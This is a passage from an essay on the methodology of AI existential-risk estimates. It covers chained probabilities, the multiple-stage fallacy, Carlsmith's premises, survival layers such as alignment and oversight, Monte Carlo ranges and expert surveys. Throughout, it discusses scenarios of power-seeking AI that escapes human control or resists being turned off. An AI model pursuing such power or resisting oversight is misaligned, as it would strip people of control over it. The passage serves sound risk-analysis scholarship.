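Their argument begins with a fairly hopeful person who gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving through one of the two plateaus. That leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI emerges. To keep the total risk at or below 5%, this person must put the chance of then surviving through alignment or oversight at 75% or more, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The philosophers conclude that optimists must hold quite strong attitudes about the individual routes.

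The arithmetic is right, but 75% is less demanding than it sounds because it is the combined success rate of two layers. If alignment succeeds half the time, and oversight succeeds in half of the cases where alignment has failed, together they succeed 75% of the time. With four equal layers, a 53% chance of success for each brings the risk below 5%, and 60% brings it to 2.6%. Few people would call 60% a strong attitude. Very low risk estimates require more confidence that each layer would succeed if all the earlier ones had failed. A risk of 1% requires about 68% for every layer, 0.1% requires about 82%, and 0.01% requires 90%. The model is therefore a good argument against dismissing the danger entirely, but a much weaker one against putting the risk at 2% or 3%.

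The philosophers could reply that even 60% is too generous, and most of their paper gives reasons for thinking so. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though every developer could gain by breaking it. Doubts about whether larger language models will ever learn to plan, or whether the supply of human text will run out, may be relevant to the next few decades but not to the next few millennia. These are fair points, and they show how much the estimates depend on the time frame. Someone who cares about the next fifty years can accept all of them and still enter 80% for the technical plateau.

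The argument therefore needs reasons for values near 50% and can't use 50% as a default for ignorance. A reader who knows nothing and enters 50% everywhere gets 6.25% from the four layers but 19% from the economists' tree, and the same ignorance can't imply both.

The calculation also needs a complete list of the ways to survive. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who replied in the same journal, argues that any route missing from the list makes the estimate too high, so the result is best read as an upper bound. Cappelen and his colleagues had considered adding a layer for other survival stories, but saw no obvious reason why it would vindicate the strong optimist. They are probably right, because the strong optimist needs a risk as low as 0.01%. But their own claim concerns a risk of about 5%, and a single overlooked route with a 50% chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's estimate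 from 6.25% to 3.1%.

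## How the choice of steps changes the answer

Whoever lists the steps in an argument chooses how many there are, and that number affects the result when people avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%. Suppose someone thinks "probably" about every step and enters 80% each time. With six steps, the result is 0.8^6, or 26%. If a colleague splits the same argument into twelve smaller steps and the person still enters 80% for each, the result is 7%.

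Splitting a step in two shouldn't change the overall chance of getting through it. If an 80% step is split into two equally likely halves, each should be given about 89%, the square root of 0.8, but few people raise their estimates that carefully.

| Number of steps | Result if every step gets 80% | Value each step needs to keep the result at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 64% |
| 6 | 26% | 80% |
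| 12 | 7% | 89% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 95% |

In a disjunctive model, the same habit pushes the result up. Someone who finds a route to disaster unlikely but doesn't want to rule it out might enter 5%. With ten independent routes at 5% each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If asked only for the chance of disaster by any route, the same person might also have said 5%, which would imply about 0.5% for each of the ten routes.

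The routes may not be independent. Ten routes at 5% each give a total of 50% if no two can happen together, but only 5% if they are ten descriptions of one event. Routes to an AI catastrophe also tend to share conditions. Suppose all ten require very powerful AI, which has a 50% chance of arriving. Each route then has a 10% chance once such AI arrives, and if the routes are otherwise independent, the total is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 33%.

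### Trump's six stages

The best-known example of a chain going wrong is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver, the editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, described "six stages of doom" that awaited Trump's campaign. A candidate with an average chance of 52% at each of six stages has a 2% chance of getting through them all. Silver's figure was about 5% a month later, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, and 12 or 13% in early January 2016, according to Morris (2016). Trump won the nomination that year.

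Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has long warned about AI, used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his three-part account of the fallacy.

The first error is failing to condition on the earlier steps. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver considered the later stages, he pictured the weak candidate he believed in at the time. He should have pictured a candidate who had already surprised everyone by winning the early ones. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is strong, with a 95% chance of surviving each stage, and a 90% chance that he is weak, with a 45% chance at each. His chance at the first stage is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45, or 50%. Entering 50% for all six stages gives 1.6%. The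 correct answer is

0.1 × 0.95^6 + 0.9 × 0.45^6 = 8.1%

This is five times as high because each stage he survives is evidence that he is strong. The correct conditional probabilities for the six stages are 50%, 55%, 62%, 71%, 79% and 86%. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than experiencing one.

The second error is to ignore routes that skip a step. If the outcome can be reached in several ways, some of the listed steps aren't necessary, and multiplying by their probabilities makes the result too low. Yudkowsky doesn't think this error played a critical role in Silver's forecast. The third error is the preference for middling probabilities shown in the first table. An author who has this preference can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough steps, and Yudkowsky notes that a motivated sceptic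 will be tempted to list more.

Silver's forecast is weaker evidence for the fallacy than its fame suggests. Events with a 2% chance do happen one time in fifty, though Silver didn't blame bad luck. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him admitting "a big mistake", which was that the early forecasts weren't based on a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, broadly agrees and says the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. On this account, Silver's main fault was setting the evidence aside, which he could have done without dividing the campaign into stages.

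Still, splitting the forecast into stages made it easy to reach a very low number. Silver later suggested that he should have started from 10 to 12%. With six equal stages, a 69% chance at each gives 11%, while a 52% chance at each gives 2%. Most people would struggle to say whether 52% or 69% better described an unusual candidate's chances at a stage eight months away.

### Whether to stop multiplying

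The chain rule is valid for a chain of any length, but the name "multiple-stage fallacy" can mislead people into rejecting every long chain without examining it. Yudkowsky's criticism is about the probabilities people assign and the steps they treat as necessary.

jefftk is the blogger Jeff Kaufman, and he had a personal reason to reply. Yudkowsky had called one of his posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. It estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a company would freeze his body at death and somebody would later revive him. jefftk answers that he did condition each step on the earlier ones. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for instance, was the chance of that happening in a world where society hadn't collapsed. He gave a low probability to the worry that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a society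 that had got that far would have cheap computers.

He also considered other routes, such as repairing the frozen body directly, but put that below 0.1%. He denies being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up. He accepts that it is hard to imagine early successes vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admits that the many "other" categories in his first version together implied a 75% chance of failure for unlisted reasons.

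jefftk defends the method by pointing out that businesses use chains all the time. To predict how many website visitors will become customers, a company estimates the share who get through each step and multiplies. He says this works fairly well, and much better than guessing the final share directly. But a company can watch thousands of visitors at every step and correct a bad estimate within a week. Someone estimating the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity has no such data. The comparison therefore supports multiplying measured rates more than multiplying guesses, and jefftk asks for more examples before deciding whether the method usually helps.

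Carlsmith knew of the fallacy when he chose his six premises, and he lists the same three dangers. He points out that compressing an argument into one or two premises is also dangerous, because it can hide how many things must be true. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Someone who refuses to multiply still has to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and a direct guess may hide all the same biases.

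As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises. He kept the first premise at 65%. If it holds, he gave a 35% chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Given both, he put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%. The product is 4.6%, close to the 5.1% he got from six premises. It should have been slightly higher than 5.1%, because the three premises hold in any future where all six do, but he doesn't claim enough precision for a gap that small to matter. He also rephrased the argument in terms of things going well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

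The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Carlsmith doubts that the exercise removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps and knew what total to expect. A better test would give the short version to one group of people and the long version to another.

He concedes that some routes skip a step. Somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, or deploy unsafe ones by accident. His product is therefore a lower bound on the risk he describes, and he would add a percentage point or two for the missing cases. The correction is small because he thinks the premises cover most of his worries, and he would be much less worried if one of them turned out to be false.

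### A dispute over five stages

The argument has continued over a newer estimate by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the blogger set out five ways humanity might escape disaster from superintelligent AI with bad goals.

| What could prevent the disaster | Chance that it does, if the earlier ones have failed | Chance that all so far have failed |
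|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods of alignment | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI systems cause a near miss, and people shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI cannot overpower humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long rebuttal that accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. The blogger had anticipated this, writing that he was conditioning on the earlier failures and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. Even if each of five stages of the disaster had a 90% chance, he noted, the chance of all five would be only 59%. He added that a candidate in Silver's case who wins three stages will probably win the rest, but he saw no similar guarantee that everyone dies once training has failed to make AI safe.

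Harms's best objection concerns the two stages given a 70% chance of success. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has failed, yet one of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism there is that developers can steer an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. The second stage already relied on this method, so the same evidence lowers the estimated risk twice. If removing the overlap reduces the third stage's chance of success to 40%, the estimated risk doubles to 5.2%.

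Harms also asks why these are separate stages. The two could form one stage called "alignment works", for which the figures imply a 91% chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). Someone who was asked that single question first might well have said 70%, which would make the final answer 8.6% instead of 2.6%. This doesn't prove that 91% is wrong, but anyone who accepts 2.6% should be willing to state the 91% directly, and many readers who accept "70%" twice would hesitate to do so.

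Harms later added a correction. He had taken the second stage to mean one technique, training on people's ratings of a model's answers, but a reader pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant today's methods in general. Harms accepts that much of his section on that stage may fail as a result. The charge of double counting still holds, and may even be stronger, because a broader second stage leaves fewer methods for the third.

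The missing routes to catastrophe make a larger difference. The five stages cover only AI that escapes human control, but a person could also use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity. Bentham's Bulldog gives such misuse an 8% chance elsewhere in his review, so his total for the two dangers is about 10%, four times the headline figure. Harms adds other possibilities, such as people slowly giving up power in order to compete, or one rogue system threatening everybody with a weapon while most AI is well behaved.

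Harms also shows how to misuse the method in the other direction. The modest-sounding assumption that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI each year gives a 63% chance of disaster over a century. He presents this as an absurd way to reason, and the same arithmetic makes a long list of conditions look reassuring.

### Ignorance and the four layers

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, considers someone who, unlike both sides of that dispute, has no opinion about any of the stages. Such a person might give each of the four layers proposed by Cappelen and colleagues a 50% chance of working, which gives a total risk of 6.25%. Grossi argues that this calculation does not account for how the layers depend on one another.

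Humans would probably use AI to oversee very powerful AI, and that works only if the supervising AI is itself aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into a kind that relies on aligned AI and a kind that doesn't. Knowing nothing about either, he gives each half of the 50%. If alignment has failed, the first kind is impossible, which leaves oversight with a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing:

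0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

He calls this roughly a 33% increase, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is a 50% increase. He then adds a third kind of oversight, which depends on a ban on research into powerful AI. By the time anyone needs oversight, the ban has failed as well. Only a third of the original 50% chance that oversight works remains, so oversight fails 83% of the time and the risk is 10.4%.

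The dependence is real, but the size of Grossi's correction is doubtful. Cappelen and colleagues ask for the chance that oversight works after everything else has failed, so a person who answered that question with 50% has nothing to correct. Grossi's recalculation applies to someone who instead entered a general estimate of the chance that oversight works.

Even then, Grossi's 25% assumes that oversight without aligned AI is equally likely to work whether or not alignment has failed. Cappelen and colleagues define oversight as a route that saves humanity only when alignment has not saved it. On that definition, the whole 25% falls within the half of cases where alignment fails, so the conditional chance is 0.25 / 0.5, or 50% again, and the risk returns to 6.25%. Grossi acknowledges that the principle he relies on, of giving equal chances to possibilities one can't tell apart, is controversial.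 His example shows why, since the answer depends on the step at which one applies the principle.

He makes this point himself about a fifth layer for "other survival stories". If that layer has a 50% chance of working, it halves the original risk to 3.1%. If we then learn that it contains four separate stories and give each a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. Counting the stories separately has raised the layer's chance of working from 50% to 94%. For the layer to stay at 50%, each story would need a chance of only 16%.

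Grossi concludes that no number or range for the unknown stories has a sensible basis, so any estimate of doom depends on an assumption about them. That is right if we know nothing about the unknown stories, but someone with a reason to think the list is nearly complete can still give them a low value, and has to defend it.

His other objection is that a failed attempt at one layer can weaken a later one. Accidents at nuclear power stations reduced funding for reactor research, he suggests, and left the world with older and less safe designs. A failed attempt to ban powerful AI might similarly leave safety researchers with outdated methods when it arrives. Suppose every layer has a 50% chance of success, but a failed ban cuts oversight's chance to 30%. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 8.75%. With no attempt at a ban, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so attempting the ban still lowers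 the risk. But if the ban had less than about a 29% chance of success, attempting it would increase the risk. Four fixed inputs can't represent this, because the last one depends on what people attempted earlier.

### Upper and lower bounds

Dung reads the four-layer result as an upper bound on the probability of doom and proposes pairing it with a lower bound from arguments like Carlsmith's. Those arguments give too low a probability if they leave out ways for disaster to happen. One could add the probabilities from several such arguments, such as one about AI with bad goals and one about deliberate misuse, as long as each later argument assumes that the disasters in the earlier ones haven't happened.

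Dung's main example of a forgotten story is a world with many superhuman AI systems. Some are hostile to humans, and humans can't detect or disable them, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives in this story without a technical barrier, a ban, alignment of every system or human oversight. Dung doesn't think a catch-all layer solves the problem, because nobody can estimate the combined chance of stories they haven't thought of.

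In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their model gives an upper bound in principle, and are happy to add a world of many AI systems as a fifth story. They are less sure that such a world would be safer. In a simple version, where half of the systems are aligned and everybody bargains, humans survive with about half of the world's resources, which a cautious person would prefer to a 50% chance of everything. But the systems might fight instead, hostile ones might find it easy to destroy humanity, and aligned ones might be less capable because of the work needed to make them safe.

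The three philosophers also doubt that forgotten stories make their estimate much too high. They compare making the estimate to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. He might stay away for an unlisted reason, but that would be odd. But the comparison assumes what Dung questions. We know why people miss parties because we have seen it happen many times, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman AI.

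Dung's proposal also helps catch mistakes, because a lower bound above the upper bound means there is an error. Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% covers only the years to 2070 and only AI that seeks power. Anyone who accepts it and also enters 50% for each of the four layers gets a risk of 6.25% over a few thousand years. That is less than the risk they accepted for a few decades, so at least one set of inputs must be wrong.

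Neither figure is a true mathematical bound, though, because each allows for items missing from the list but not for wrong values for the items on it. If Carlsmith's 40% for one of his premises should have been 10%, his product could be far above the true risk, even if he left out many disasters.

### Letting the steps race each other

Chains like Carlsmith's also include the probability that each condition holds by 2070, but not the order in which events happen. That order may matter, because if safety researchers find a lasting solution before dangerous systems take over, the remaining steps of the disaster can't happen.

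Suppose a chain gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, expected around 2055, and researchers expect a solution around 2060. If both dates were certain, the solution would arrive too late and the risk would stay at 10%. If each date could instead fall up to ten years earlier or later, with every date in that range equally likely, the solution would come first in 28% of cases and the risk would fall to 7.2%, even though the central dates are unchanged.

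One modeller rebuilt Carlsmith's chain as such a race, with probabilities and dates from a survey of people concerned about AI risk. The typical respondent expected catastrophe, if it came, in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060, but about a fifth expected the solution first. Over thousands of simulations, adding the race lowered the chance of catastrophe from AI outside human control from 9.8% to 6.7%, a fall of about a third. Both versions used the same survey answers, so the difference reflects structural uncertainty, and more accurate answers alone would not have revealed that the race was missing.

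Part of the fall comes from simulated races in which another disaster, such as a nuclear war, destroyed civilisation before AI could. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that ends the danger completely, whereas a partial solution that new AI systems outgrow would help much less. Safety research may also be limited by something other than time, in which case waiting wouldn't bring a solution closer. Even with a race, the estimate could move back above 9.8% if the model also let the chance of containing a rogue system shrink as AI improved, because later years would then be more dangerous than earlier ones.

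## Replacing single values with ranges

The race model gives each date a range instead of a single value, and an author can treat any other input the same way. Sandberg and colleagues use a simplified Drake equation to show how much this can matter. The equation multiplies nine factors to give the probability that a civilisation arises around a star. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely.

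The usual approach enters the middle value, 0.1, nine times. The product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10^44. A Monte Carlo simulation handles the same factors like this:

1. Draw a random value between 0 and 0.2 for each of the nine factors.
2. Multiply the nine values, then multiply by 100 billion to get the expected number of civilisations, N.
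3. Work out the chance that such a galaxy is empty, which is very close to e^−N, and record both numbers.
4. Repeat many thousands of times, then average the results or count how many fall in a given range.

In the simulation by Sandberg and colleagues, using ranges greatly increased the chance of an empty galaxy, to 21.45%. The mean number of civilisations, N, was still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. But the median was only about 9, since a minority of simulated galaxies with hundreds or thousands of civilisations pulled the mean far above it.

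"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" first draws each factor in the Drake equation at random from values other scientists had published. This gives a mean of 53 million civilisations, a median of 100 and a 30% chance of fewer than one. The paper then uses its own, wider ranges, which give a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32 and a 52% chance of fewer than one. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from how often life begins, which the paper considers uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor fixed at its most optimistic published value, the chance of fewer than one civilisation is 41%.

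The same procedure works for the invented agent example. Suppose the three ranges in its sensitivity table cover all possible values, and that equal percentage steps within each range are equally likely. One draw might be 950 million runs, a powerful share of 0.7% and a failure rate of 1 in 400,000, which gives 17 incidents a year. Another might be 1.1 billion runs, 1.5% and 1 in 5 million, which gives 3. Over many draws, the median is about 10 incidents, as before, but the mean is 23, and the middle 90% of results range from about 1 to 89.

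### A headline risk of 1.6%

The health economist Bates applied the method to Carlsmith's premises in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay also posted under the pseudonym Froolow. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI.

Bates collected the inputs with an online survey of readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but assumed that advanced AI arrives, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases where somebody deliberately tells an AI to destroy humanity. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave a risk of 18.7%.

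Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent at random for every step and multiplied the six answers, so a single result could combine the views of six people. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The ordinary mean was 9.7%.

The headline figure of 1.6% is a different average, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds for all n results together, takes the nth root, and converts that back into a probability. Bates preferred to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and warned that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

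The low results occur because one low answer can make the product small, and no high answer can fully make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step can't raise that even if it is certain.

This mechanism explains only part of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. The 18.7% came from taking the geometric mean of odds for each question and then multiplying the resulting probabilities. Taking the ordinary mean for each question instead gives 9.7% without any simulation. The rest of the fall, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from how Bates averaged the 5,000 results. The random draws showed how widely the results varied, but they didn't lower the mean.

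### Which average to act on

Readers of the essay objected that for an event that either happens or doesn't, the ordinary mean is the probability to act on. Suppose someone picks at random between two coins, one that lands heads 1% of the time and one that does so 49% of the time, and flips it once. The chance of heads is the ordinary mean, 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. A bet that wins $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails gains $5 on average, but a person who used 9% would turn it down, expecting to lose $11 on average.

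In Bates's results, 5% of simulations have a risk of at least 50%. Those simulations alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%. The Drake equation is different because the question there is whether N is below one, and wider ranges do change how much of the spread lies below one.

Bates replied that any average is only a snapshot and that the spread was the main point. Suppose you learn that a careless electrician wired some of the houses in your street. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. The average might be 10%, but preparing for a 10% risk would suit none of the houses. It would make more sense to find out who wired yours. Bates therefore wanted funders to spend more on learning whether AI is a high or a low risk. Risk analysts in other fields also report more than an average. *The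 Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes increasingly detailed methods, from identifying the worst case to drawing a family of curves that show the probability of each level of harm and the analyst's confidence in that probability.

That is a good reason to study the spread, but the survey measured a different kind of spread. Two respondents may both answer 50%, one because the outcome looks like a coin toss and the other because alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and they can't tell which. The simulation treats both answers the same way, although only the second respondent is describing two kinds of world that research could tell apart. The survey therefore shows that about half of all random combinations of respondents' answers multiply to less than 3%, which is different from a 50% chance that we live in a low-risk world.

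Geometric averaging also gives very low answers a lot of influence. If nine people say 20% and one says one in a million, the ordinary mean is 18% and the geometric mean of odds is 6.7%. Very high answers can pull the average up just as strongly, but a product of six probabilities can easily fall to one in a million and hardly ever rises to 99.9999%. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, at a reader's suggestion, the headline estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates accepted that this was an important limitation.

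Defenders of the geometric mean say it beat the ordinary mean in two large tests of combining forecasts, and they point out that an ordinary mean gives a single alarmed expert too much weight. But those tests combined forecasts that people had actually made, whereas Bates's 5,000 results mix answers from people who may disagree about everything.

Another reader doubted the answers themselves, arguing that some respondents had probably chosen values near 50% to avoid seeming overconfident, or had forgotten to assume that the earlier steps had happened. Bates replied that doubts about the model's structure would need a separate essay. The original essay contains a partial answer, since Bates had found that people's direct estimates of the total risk roughly matched the product of their six answers. Merging steps to leave a chain of four also hardly changed the 1.6%, although it made very low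 results less common. The matching estimates show that respondents were consistent, but someone who wants a particular total can easily choose six answers that produce it.

### When the inputs move together

Drawing each answer from a different person assumes that the steps are independent, so that an optimistic answer to one question doesn't make an optimistic answer to the next more or less likely. Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" to failures of this assumption. For example, suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. If the steps are independent, the mean of the product is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. The median is 0.2³ × 0.8³, or 0.4%, because the typical case has three low steps and three high ones.

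Suppose instead that all six steps are high or low together, perhaps because they all depend on how hard it is to control a very capable system. The product is then either 0.2^6, which is almost zero, or 0.8^6, which is 26%. The mean is 13%, more than eight times as high as when the steps vary independently, although the range for each step is the same.

| Value of each step (equal chances) | Median, independent | Mean, independent | Mean, all move together |
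|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.07% | 1.6% | 27% |

Widening the ranges has no effect on the mean while the steps are independent. It raises the mean only when the steps move together. For two inputs, the rule is

mean of (x × y) = mean of x × mean of y + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive when x and y tend to be high together, and zero when they are independent. An author concerned with the mean should therefore work at least as hard on how the inputs are linked as on how wide to make their ranges.

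Bates's survey allows a rough test of this. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives 42 products with a mean of about 17%, compared with just under 10% when the simulation mixes answers from different respondents. Missing answers affect the comparison slightly, but it suggests that mixing lowered the mean risk by almost half. Bates considered an error of this size tolerable in an estimate that was uncertain by a factor of ten or more. That is reasonable for the claim that uncertainty is large, but the error weakens a headline result meant to show that other people's estimates were too high.

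Keeping the answers together has a flaw too. They may move together more than the real probabilities do, because a respondent's optimism may be a habit of mind rather than knowledge about the world. Analysts can choose a degree of linkage between the two extremes with a copula, a function that joins separate ranges so that high values tend to occur together. The strength of the link is then another input that needs evidence.

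Two results can also be linked because the formula uses the same input in both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate whether AI could speed up its own development without limit. For that to happen, an efficiency ratio and a capability ratio must both exceed 1. The six inputs come from unrelated data, so the simulation draws them independently. But the growth of research effort is the denominator of both ratios, so a low value raises both. If each ratio had a 50% chance of exceeding 1, the chance that both do would be 25% if they were independent and 50% if they always moved together.

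### An interactive version of Carlsmith's model

The interactive model based on Carlsmith's premises also replaces his values with ranges. For each premise, it uses a curve fitted to the answers of researchers who had reviewed his report. Users can select the reviewers they trust, enter their own values, and decide how much weight to give broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. The reviewers' median estimate of the risk was about 9%, but individual estimates differed greatly.

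The model also lets users widen all six ranges together. When they start from Carlsmith's own values, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. The model's builders conclude that the risk hasn't really fallen, because the same method can give the opposite result. If humanity survives only when six things all go right, wider ranges lower the median chance of survival, so being less certain seems to make the world more dangerous. The mean gives the same answer whether the steps describe what must go wrong or what must go right.

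A workshop of research fellows later discussed the model and proposed changes that could not be made by replacing single values with ranges. Several participants wanted to split Carlsmith's third premise in two, separating the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system from the difficulty of building a safe one, because both kinds of system could exist at the same time and the safe ones might help with defence. They also thought a trillion dollars of damage was an odd intermediate step for a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. They recommended raising the weight of the broader arguments from its default setting to equal that of the detailed model.

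### Changing one input or all of them

The sensitivity tables for the agent example and the agnostic decision tree mostly changed one input at a time. According to *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022), most applications still do this. The method is easy to understand, but it leaves out combined changes, which affected the decision tree's result far more than any single change did.

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. Its aim, in the words of the statisticians Saltelli and Sobol', is to "apportion the output uncertainty to the uncertainty in the input factors". The usual measures, called Sobol' indices, compare variances, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For an input x and a result R, they are

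first-order index = variance of (mean of R given x) / variance of R

total index = mean of (variance of R given all inputs except x) / variance of R

The first-order index is the share of the variance we would expect to remove by learning x exactly. The total index is the share we would expect to remain if we learned every input except x, so it includes the effects of x in combination with other inputs. We estimate both by computer, holding some inputs fixed, redrawing the rest, and measuring how much the result changes.

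For six independent steps of 0.2 or 0.8, each step has a first-order index of only 7%, so a research programme that settled one step would remove little of the uncertainty. The six steps individually account for 41% of the variance. The other 59% comes from combinations, since a high value for one step makes little difference while another is low. Including these combinations, each step has a total index of 31%. The simulations in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) had a similar result, with no single factor explaining the spread. But if all six steps were always high or low together, learning one would remove all the uncertainty.

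*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) counts a method as global if it tries each input's full range, even one input at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) also requires the inputs to vary at the same time. The stricter definition is more useful when inputs are multiplied, because varying one input at a time, even over its full range, misses the cases where several are high.

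That definition also covers a simple method used by Bates, who sorted the simulations into safe ones, with a risk below 3%, and dangerous ones, with a risk above 35%, and then looked for the inputs that differed most between the two groups. One of the most informative was the chance that AI systems seeking power would go on to disempower humanity permanently. Simulations in which this chance was below about 50% were much more likely to be safe. Differing estimates of this chance also accounted for most of the gap between experts and other respondents. The experts gave people about a one in four chance of stopping a misbehaving AI, while the others gave them roughly even odds.

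### What value would reverse the conclusion

In a break-even analysis, the author chooses a result that would change their mind and calculates how far an input would have to move to produce it. Suppose somebody accepts Carlsmith's original total of 5.1% but would think differently about a risk below 3%. If the other premises stay fixed, the probability of the first would have to fall from 65% to 38%, or that of the third from 40% to 23%.

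Break-even values don't require anyone to supply a range. A reader who couldn't say whether the third premise should be 35% or 50% may still be confident that it is above 23%. But like other one-at-a-time methods, calculating a break-even value for each premise separately misses the effect of small changes to several premises together. Lowering all six premises by about 9% of their value, for example from 65% to 59% and from 40% to 37%, also brings the total to 3%, and few people could defend their estimates against changes that small.

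An author can also calculate a break-even value for the link between inputs. In the example with six steps of 0.2 or 0.8, the mean is 1.6% if the steps are independent. Suppose a shared cause might make all six high or low together, and that they are otherwise independent. The mean passes 3% once the chance of a shared cause exceeds about 12%. Anyone who relies on the 1.6% should therefore be able to explain why that chance is below 12%.

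### Why ranges around guesses are still guesses

A range shows uncertainty better than a single value does, but somebody still has to choose its ends and how probability is spread between them. In the agent example, equal percentage steps within each range were equally likely, and the mean was 23 incidents a year. If equal absolute steps are equally likely instead, the mean rises to 63, even though the ends stay the same. Either version could pass for a neutral choice.

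The effect can be much larger when the range covers many orders of magnitude. In one thought experiment, a cosmologist who has no idea how likely some exotic disaster is assigns a 1% chance to each factor-of-ten interval between 10^−100 and 1. The median is 10^−50, but the mean is 0.43%, or 1 in 230, and almost all of it comes from the top of the range. If he had capped the probability at 10%, the mean would have been about 1 in 2,300. If he had instead started the range at 10^−10, it would have been 4.3%, about a hundred times higher than with the cap. He has no evidence for either endpoint.

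Grossi distinguishes between risk and uncertainty. In the usual sense of these words, a gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, because the probabilities are known, while the cosmologist faces uncertainty. A simulation requires probabilities, so running one means treating his uncertainty as if it were risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that people dispute the structure of AI catastrophe scenarios as well as the values. A simulation varies the values but uses the same formula in every run unless its author supplies others.

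Asking experts better questions can help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Their confidence matters because authors often treat the ends of a range as absolute limits. In the agent example, a 10% chance that powerful agents fail once in 10,000 runs, which is ten times the top of the range, raises the mean from 23 incidents a year to 127.

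## Where the input values come from

Most P(doom) figures come from asking people what they think. An author can also ask experts about each step of a scenario, or use a measured rate, and these sources usually give better inputs. But a measured rate can mislead readers more than an opinion, because it looks more reliable.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The 1,321 researchers who answered the extinction question in the 2023 survey gave probabilities from 0% to 100%. According to Kauk, the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points. With so many answers, the sampling error of the mean is only about 1.2 points either way. A larger survey would estimate the average opinion more precisely, but it would not reduce the disagreement or show whether the average opinion is right.

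Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind this disagreement by asking 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements. He found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

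These beliefs correspond to separate inputs in a chain like Carlsmith's, so people in one cluster tend to enter several low values and people in the other tend to enter several high ones. Averaging each input across the two clusters produces a set of values that hardly anyone holds.

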